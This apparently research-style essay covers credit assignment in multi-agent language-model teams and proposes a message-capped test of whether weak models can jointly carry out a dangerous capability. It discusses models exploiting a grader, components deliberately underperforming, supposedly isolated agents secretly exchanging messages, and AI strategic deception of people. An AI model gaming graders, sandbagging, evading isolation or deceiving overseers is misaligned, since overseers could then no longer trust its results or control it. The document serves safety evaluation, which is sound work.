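### Rewards for influence and for starting over

Zhang and colleagues stopped dividing by the number of turns, which only partly fixed the problem. They then added a small reward for messages that influence the next message.

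The score compares the probability of the next message with and without the earlier message. If a planner's question raises the probability of the reasoner's reply from 5% to 20%, the difference is log₂(20/5) = 2 bits. But in training, each message has only one continuation, so a single score may depend on how that continuation happens to be worded. Generating many continuations for every message would take too much compute.

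Instead, Zhang and colleagues average the scores of similar messages from different attempts. A small model converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and messages count as similar if their lists have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. "Which letters are repeated?" and "Does any letter occur twice?" would probably count as similar. If their scores are 2 bits and 1 bit, each gets 1.5 bits.

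The new score is called "Shapley-inspired", but it only loosely resembles a Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging what a member adds to every possible group of other members. The new score averages only over similar messages.

The published formula also seems to have its sign reversed. It subtracts the log-probability with the message from the log-probability without it, so a message that makes the next one more likely gets a negative score. The training objective adds this score with a positive weight, which would discourage the influence it is meant to encourage. This may be a misprint, since Zhang and colleagues report that both components became more influential, but it is worth checking before repeating the experiment.

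The other new reward addresses the danger that a model may stick to an early mistake in longer conversations. Zhang and colleagues let the reasoner write a special marker to signal that it is discarding its previous replies and starting over. To judge whether restarting was a good decision, they hide the replies from before the restart and measure how the probability of the final answer changes.

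| Final answer | More likely with old replies hidden | Less likely with old replies hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | +1 |

The paper's example of a useful restart is not very convincing, because the restart did not correct any mistake. The problem asks for the area of a quadrilateral whose corners lie where two parabolas meet a circle. The reasoner found all four corners correctly, restarted, and listed the same four corners again. The planner then calculated the area.

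Zhang and colleagues estimated what each part of the method adds by training versions without that part. The table gives unweighted averages over the four benchmarks they used for this comparison, again with the 7-billion-parameter model.

| System | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% |
| Without restarts | 47.2% |
| Single model trained alone | 46.2% |
| Still dividing by the number of turns | 45.0% |
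| Without the influence reward | 43.6% |
| ReMA | 41.0% |

Without the influence reward, or with the old division by turns, the team did worse than a single model. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show which component did the work in each version. Some of the benchmarks are also small. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, the full method beat the single model by one problem.

The full team also had other advantages over the single model. Its training encouraged longer conversations, and the comparison doesn't control for the number of tokens. Because the original model rarely restarted on its own, Zhang and colleagues also trained it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart. Some of the gain may come from these examples or from extra computation.

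### What an influence score can miss

Influence scores help detect a component whose messages the others ignore. Blank replies barely affect the next message, and the score can show this even when the team's accuracy stays the same. But a high score isn't evidence of useful work, because it only measures whether the next message changed. If the planner writes "answer in French", nearly every token of the reply changes, but the maths doesn't. A wrong number can also be very influential. In the ELLIPSE example, the reasoner's final reply copied the planner's mistake.

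A low score can be just as misleading. A reviewer that checks a correct calculation and writes "no errors found" may hardly affect the next message, though the check was worth doing. If two components report the same essential fact, hiding one report changes little because the other remains. A fact from the first turn may not matter until the fifth, so a score based on the next message would miss its importance.

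A component can earn a reward for influence by writing messages that are distinctive and easy to react to, whether or not they help. The reward for right answers limits this, and Zhang and colleagues gave influence a weight of only 0.1. Even so, once a team has trained on an influence score, a rise in that score is weak evidence of better collaboration. When Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded each turn with an automatic grader's verdict, training collapsed within about 30 steps, which they attribute to the model exploiting the grader.

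A message's effect on the final answer would be a better measure. An experimenter could hide one message, let the team finish the problem many times, and compare how often it gets the right answer with and without that message. This takes far more computation than one extra pass through the model, but it is practical after training, when the experimenter needs only a sample of problems. Replacing a component with a weaker one tests that component's overall contribution.

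### Free-riding and pseudo-parallelism

A component free-rides when it shares in the team's reward without contributing to the result. A blank reply is easy to notice in a conversation between two components, but free-riding in a large team is much harder to spot. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026; a different Zhang), a survey, cites Moonshot's report that its Kimi K2.5 system can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps. If every step gets the same credit for the final answer, the reward provides almost no information about which steps mattered.

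The survey proposes recording an "orchestration trace", a timeline of who started which component, what they delegated and sent to each other, which tools they used, and how they combined the results. The trace can help detect pseudo-parallelism, in which several components run at once but hardly divide the work. For example, suppose a team takes a job that one component could do in 60 minutes and splits it into four parts that take 55, 5, 5 and 5 minutes. All four components are busy at the start, but the team still needs 55 minutes, and one component does almost 80% of the work. Pseudo-parallelism also occurs if all four research the same question and the planner uses only one report.

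A planner rewarded for each component it starts may start some that have nothing useful to do. A reward for finishing sooner is better, but the planner can earn it by running four copies of the same search if the first to finish ends the job. The survey also lists rewards for splitting the task correctly and combining the results well, which come closer to measuring what an experimenter wants to know.

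Like a transcript, though, a trace doesn't show which component did the difficult reasoning. There is also little research on this. The survey classifies a curated selection of 84 works, and only two of them assign reward or credit to individual messages. Only one of those two estimates what would have happened with a different message.

### When a limit produces reusable parts

Some earlier experiments trained components that had to invent their own language. In Kottur, Moura and colleagues' *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), the answerer sees an object, such as a green dotted square, and the questioner has to name two of its three attributes, such as colour and shape. Each attribute has four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The two components each send one symbol per round for two rounds, and the symbols have no meaning when training starts.

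Kottur and colleagues studied when the invented language becomes compositional, meaning that it has separate symbols for properties such as "green" and "square" that the components can recombine. They trained the pair on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
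| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

All three pairs got every training object right, so their training scores hid the difference.

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own code. The questioner looked up the code and picked out the two attributes it needed. This made the questions useless, much like the blank replies in ReMA. It also meant the pair had no code for a new object.

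With 12 answer symbols, the questioner did communicate which attributes it needed, but only in the first round. The answerer then used a different pair of symbols for each combination of values, and no symbol had a meaning of its own.

In the last setting, the limit ruled out the shortcut. Naming one of 64 objects takes 6 bits, but two symbols from a set of four carry only 4. That is exactly enough for the 16 possible answers once the answerer knows which attributes to describe, so the pair had to use the questions. The answerer also had no memory, so it couldn't tell the first round from the second and give a symbol a different meaning in each. The questioner learned to ask for one attribute at a time, and the answerer learned a symbol for each value.

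The test was very small, with 78 cases (six possible questions about each of 13 held-out objects), and the three scores correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers. Kottur and colleagues also reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory in the same step, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) calls the last setting extreme because someone has to know the minimum number of symbols in advance. This is the planner problem again, because the experimenters largely decided how the pair would divide the task when they chose four symbols and erased the memory.

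### When a limit only makes things worse

A tight limit can also discourage messages built from reusable parts. In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (2019), Resnick, Gupta and colleagues trained a speaker to describe six attributes with ten values each, a million combinations in all. The speaker sent a string of 19 to 25 bits, and a listener had to recover all six values. There were no questions, so every message had to describe the whole combination.

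The table compares four codes that could do this. The last column counts the entries that the speaker and listener would have to remember.

| Code | Bits needed | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Each attribute separately | 6 × 4 = 24 | 60 |
| Attributes in pairs | 3 × 7 = 21 | 300 |
| Attributes in threes | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2,000 |
| Every combination separately | 20 | 1,000,000 |

Coding each attribute separately needs very little memory, but it wastes some space because four bits can distinguish 16 values and each attribute has only ten. It is therefore the first code to stop fitting when the channel shrinks. If an experimenter tightened the limit from 24 bits to 21 to get smaller parts, the code that allows the smallest parts would no longer fit.

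The results fit this trade-off. No model succeeded with 19 bits, which are too few to distinguish a million combinations. Twenty bits are just enough, but no model succeeded with those either, probably because a perfectly dense code is too hard to learn. The smallest successful models needed enough bits to describe each attribute separately, while larger models needed fewer.

Resnick and colleagues also expected models above a certain size to memorise the training examples instead of learning parts, but they found no such threshold, even at about 1.5 million parameters. One exception was a model with 971,400 parameters, which got every training example right and every validation example wrong when it had a 24-bit channel.

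Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues' *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) casts more doubt on tight limits. In a similar game, the components learned to describe new combinations almost perfectly when they had trained on enough different ones. Kottur and colleagues' pair may therefore have failed on new objects partly because there were only 64 objects. When there were at least 625 possible inputs, the smallest channel that worked allowed on average 5.9 times as many messages as there were inputs, and even larger channels did no harm.

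Languages that handled new combinations well weren't necessarily compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues tested 141 settings and found a significant relationship between compositionality and handling new combinations in only four. However, newly trained listeners learned compositional languages faster, even when the listener was a different kind of network. This matters to an experimenter who wants to replace one component, since the new one may fail just because it doesn't know the private code the old ones shared.

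A limit therefore encourages components to divide a task only if dividing it takes less communication than the shortcut. Dividing the task took less communication in Kottur and colleagues' game, but not in Resnick and colleagues'. In the invoice program, a sentence about currency units is far shorter than a file, so a 64-token cap would give components a reason to learn what to report, but not to share the thinking.

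## Testing whether a dangerous capability can be split

Well before anyone built teams of language models, people disagreed about whether a dangerous capability needs one powerful system. Both sides made claims about how tasks divide, and experimenters can test some of those claims by capping the messages between models and comparing the team's results with those of a model working alone.

### Broad capability from bounded services

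In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) bases his case for many narrow AI services, rather than one all-purpose agent, mainly on how people organise knowledge. A chemist can learn organic chemistry without learning financial management, and a company would gain little by merging the two jobs. Coordinating them is a separate task that overlaps only slightly with either. If he is right, most information stays inside a component, and short messages between components are enough.

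Drexler applies this to engineering design. One service talks to the client and another turns the client's wishes into formal specifications. Others repeatedly propose, simulate and score designs until one is good enough. He also cites a 2017 translation system in which part of a neural network sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts had the same design and specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. This suggests that a task that looks indivisible may be divisible, but it is little evidence that the experts could work separately and exchange only a few words, because they trained together and passed long lists of numbers to the rest of the network.

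Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* extends the idea to large undertakings. Competing models would propose plans, people would choose a plan with advice from other models, and specialised systems would carry out the parts. His example is spacecraft, which reach the Moon although no one person understands everything about them and no single agent controls the project. This is good evidence that people can divide very hard work, but weaker evidence that teams of weak models can, because every engineer on such a project has general human intelligence.

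Drexler offers his model partly as reassurance, since a service with a bounded task has little reason to seek power. But he accepts that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, that services could help bad actors, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent nobody designed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a way to recognise general ability spread over many models, which is to look for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a broad enough range of subjects. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports that combinations of individually restricted models have already achieved harmful results that single models did not.

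### Dangers that may need a unified view

The best reply I know of to Drexler's model would be

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler, argues that powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. His example is writing the comments themselves. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and essays, drew on his background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how to split that understanding among services, or what a service with that understanding would send to a service that writes essays.

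Ngo accepts that a powerful AI may consist of modules, but he doubts that people can specify the modules and their connections well enough to compete with a system that learns its own. He also expects that an overseer able to combine services for new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, and perhaps unlimited time to carry out and monitor its plans. Such an overseer could be as dangerous as the unified agent it replaces, which is the planner problem on a much larger scale.

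Sustained strategic deception is a dangerous capability that plausibly requires one component to see the whole situation. Suppose an AI has to mislead several people for months about what it is doing. They can compare notes, so its statements to them have to be consistent. A casual remark may matter only because of something another person said weeks earlier, and a component that sees only one conversation can't detect this. A shared record of past statements would help with consistency, but some component would still have to identify which remarks matter and change the plan.

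Ngo guesses that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too. If so, their remaining disagreement is about how well the resulting system would compete. To counter the danger of components conspiring, Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes giving them opposing roles as competitors, critics and monitors. This helps only if the builder wants a safe system, because a builder who wants a deceptive one can leave the critics out.

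In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares the dispute to a company's choice between making something and buying it. Companies tend to make what needs close coordination with their main decisions, or what they can't easily describe in a contract. By analogy, a task should be hard to split when nobody can write short instructions for its parts. Hanson thinks the critics exaggerate how often this happens. He quotes Rohin Shah, who expects services to come first but a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone can build one. Shah bases this on how often systems trained as a whole have beaten structured ones. His view has since gained some support, because one general language model now does many jobs that used to need separate systems.

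Much of this argument is about which design would win in a market, but a safety test has to account for teams that are uncompetitive and still dangerous. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson also quotes, thinks dividing cancer research into goals people can check might delay a cure by hours or perhaps months. A delay of months could ruin a company, but it would hardly stop a group that had a harmful aim and was willing to wait.

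### A test on a software migration

An experimenter can study these claims using a harmless substitute for the dangerous capability, such as planning a long software migration. The numbers in the test below are invented, except for the conversions between tokens and bits.

A company has to move 40 programs to a new computer system, and a team of four components has to write the schedule. Some programs can move only after others, and the company's documents mention these dependencies in passing. Each component gets 50,000 tokens of documents about ten of the programs. A simulator then runs the schedule, and the team succeeds if nothing breaks. The experimenter generates a new company for every case.

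She chooses a weak model and a strong one, and compares four set-ups:

- **Weak only:** four copies of the weak model, one of which writes the schedule.
- **One strong among weak:** the same team, but the strong model writes the schedule.
- **Weak alone:** one weak model with all 200,000 tokens of documents.
- **Strong alone:** one strong model with all the documents.

Both teams run with message caps of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens, and with no cap. The cap limits the total number of tokens a component sends during a case, and a message sent to two recipients counts twice. Both teams use the same general instructions, which a weak model writes before any case exists. The solo models get as much computation as a team and can use it to make several attempts and take a vote. With 200 cases for each of the ten team conditions and two solo conditions, the test takes 2,400 runs, and a score near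 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

"Alone" has to mean in one continuous context. If a model reads a quarter of the documents, writes a short note, clears its context and moves on to the next quarter, it is acting as a team whose members take turns. A developer who tests the model only in one long context could miss what it can do by working in stages and passing notes between them.

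The experimenter can estimate in advance how large the messages have to be. Suppose each component's documents contain eight dependencies. Naming an ordered pair of the 40 programs takes log₂(40 × 39) ≈ 10.6 bits, so eight pairs take about 85 bits. A dependency written in plain words, such as "payroll after billing", takes about five tokens, so all eight take about 40 and fit easily within a 64-token cap. A 16-token cap fits only three dependencies in plain words, but with a perfectly efficient code it could hold about 270 bits, more than enough for all eight.

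### Four patterns of success

Suppose the weak model alone succeeds in 12% of cases and the strong model alone in 86%. The table shows invented success rates for four possible outcomes of the test.

| Outcome | Team | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine splitting | Weak only | 15% | 58% | 74% | 77% | 75% |
| | One strong | 18% | 63% | 78% | 82% | 84% |
| Hidden solo worker | Weak only | 11% | 13% | 14% | 13% | 15% |
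| | One strong | 16% | 60% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
| Task resists splitting | Weak only | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| | One strong | 11% | 13% | 17% | 32% | 84% |
| Badly designed protocol | Weak only | 9% | 12% | 11% | 13% | 8% |
| | One strong | 12% | 15% | 16% | 18% | 31% |

If the capability is really being split, the weak team improves sharply once the list of dependencies fits under the cap, and it ends up far above the weak model alone. Replacing one member with the strong model adds little. Performance levels off at 256 tokens, when no member can forward more than a small part of the documents, so the team isn't succeeding by collecting everything in one place. As with any message cap, the experimenter still has to withhold evidence, swap members and test the planner.

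If the strong member of a mixed team asks a few well-chosen questions and works out the rest itself, the team's curve looks almost the same as if the members had split the task, but the weak team stays near 12%. An experimenter who ran only the mixed team could easily mistake this for genuine splitting.

If the task is hard to split, even the mixed team does badly until the cap is removed and the weak members can forward their documents. This could happen if the right schedule depends on small details throughout the documents. At 3.7 bits per token of ordinary prose, each component's share of the documents contains about 185,000 bits, and a message of 1,024 tokens can carry at most 9% of that.

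A badly designed protocol keeps the mixed team's score far below that of the strong model alone, even without a cap. The strong member could have collected all the documents and done the job itself, so the 55-point gap comes from how the team works. Perhaps the instructions have each component rank its programs by urgency, when the scheduler needs the dependencies between programs. Once the experimenter corrects the instructions, the results could match any of the other three patterns.

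Real curves would be less tidy. A weak team might reach 40% because it can divide most migrations but not those with long dependency chains. It would then make sense to group the cases by the length of their longest chain and draw a curve for each group.

### Why one success counts for more than many failures

One weak team that succeeds reliably and passes the controls is enough to show that the task can be split. Its success rate has to be clearly above the baselines, because even the weak model alone would get about 24 of the 200 cases right. If the team fails, that shows only that these components couldn't do the task with this plan under this cap. Another plan might work, and there are far too many possible plans to try them all.

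Even if a team fails in all 200 cases, its true success rate could be as high as about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, someone who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most when it is easy to tell which attempt worked.

A better plan can suddenly change the result. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a network of agents might quickly gain general abilities if someone introduced a smarter way of assigning tasks and tools. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) describes a similar change in a mathematical model, where better routing, better protocols or less noise in the messages can turn a loose group into a coordinated one. No agent changes in this transition, so tests of individual agents would not detect it. The finding depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't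 show how often real teams are close to such a transition. Tomašev and colleagues also note that a team could hire people for narrow jobs its AI models can't do, which a test with only AI models would miss.

An experimenter who reports failing to split a task should also report how hard she searched for a plan that works. Suppose the best of ten plans succeeds in 20% of cases and the best of a hundred in 45%. Plans are still improving as she tries more of them, so the failure of the early ones is very weak evidence that the task can't be split. The evidence is stronger if the best score hardly changes between a hundred plans and a thousand, although a completely different kind of plan might still work.

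The search can also make a plan look better than it is. With 200 cases and a true success rate of 12%, a plan's measured score has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The best of a hundred equally good plans would then score around 18% by luck. The experimenter should choose the plan on one set of cases and measure its success on another.

The tester should let strong models and people help search for a general plan for splitting the task, even when the team that will carry it out is weak. A general plan is only text, so once someone has written one that works, any weak team can use it. If only a strong model can find the plan, restricting strong models protects against the danger only until someone publishes the plan.

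### Verifying that the components are isolated

A success counts only if the components really were separate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Experimenters therefore have to verify the isolation themselves.

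In the migration test, she could put a random code word into each component's documents, then search for it in everything the other components read and write. If a code word turns up without having passed through the permitted messages, there is a leak. She should also run the team with all messages blocked. If the team still does much better than a single component with only its own quarter of the documents, either information is getting through or the case is easier than she thought. Neither check can rule out every leak, since a component could pass on the useful facts without the code word.

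### Models that do worse than they can

A model may score badly because it refuses a task or deliberately underperforms, and this can lower a team's score more than a single model's. If each of four components holds back in 20% of cases, independently of the others, and one missing contribution ruins the schedule, the team can succeed in at most 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of cases. The experimenter could therefore underestimate what the team is able to do.

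An evaluator can compare how well a component does the same job inside and outside the team. If it finds 95% of the dependencies when she asks it directly but only 60% as a team member, something other than ability is limiting it. It might be holding back or have misunderstood the instructions. Testing a similarly capable model from another developer would help to tell these explanations apart.

Underperformance can also make a task look more divisible than it is. A model that sees an entire harmful task may refuse it, while components that each see a harmless-looking part may do their work. The team then succeeds where the solo baseline fails, even though the model could have done the whole task alone if willing. The danger from the team is real, but the curve would be misleading about its cause. One advantage of a harmless stand-in, such as a software migration, is that a model has no obvious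 reason to refuse it.

### From the stand-in to a real hazard

A weak team that can plan a migration may still be unable to do anything dangerous. The migration comes with written documents, a simulator that checks the answer, and computers that don't change their behaviour to defeat the plan. A real hazard may require practical skills nobody has written down, or involve people who notice what is going on and respond. A team that can't plan the migration may also still be dangerous, because a particular hazard may require much less coordination than moving 40 programs.

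So the experimenter needs several harmless tasks to stand in for the dangerous one. They should differ in how much information has to cross between components, how many steps depend on earlier ones, how soon the team learns of a mistake, and whether an opponent reacts. She could then use the results on some tasks to predict the curve for another before running it. If the predictions fail for harmless tasks, she has little reason to trust them for a dangerous one.

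Testing the argument about deception requires a substitute task with an opponent, such as a party game in which one side has to hide its role from several other players over many rounds. Each component would talk to one player and share what it learns with the other components under a message cap. If weak teams do well with short messages, a unified view is less important for this kind of deception than it seems. If only a model that reads every conversation does well, even after a long search for better plans, that would give Ngo's side some support. But a game has fixed rules and ends after an evening, so neither result would settle what happens over months.

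### When weak models become stronger

A model is "weak" only relative to others at the time. A later cheap model may be as capable as the strong model in an earlier test, so a failure by last year's weak models is poor evidence about this year's. The experimenter should therefore record exactly which models she used and how they scored on fixed tasks.

Stronger components could make splitting either more or less important. In the model from *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine*, the number of distinct roles a group can sustain rises with the ability of its members. Less capable agents might sustain the roles of a coder and a reviewer, but not those of a whole organisation. But Yu and colleagues found that the gains from narrower contexts mostly shrank as models became more capable. If the weak model alone improves from 12% to 75% on the migration task, a team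 that also scores 75% no longer adds anything. Cheap models may at first be able to do something dangerous only as a team, and later a single cheap model may be enough.

Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show when either change happens. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tracking the hardest tasks that the best teams can solve, and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. The experimenter should rerun the old plans as well as the new ones, because a plan that failed with one generation may work unchanged with the next.
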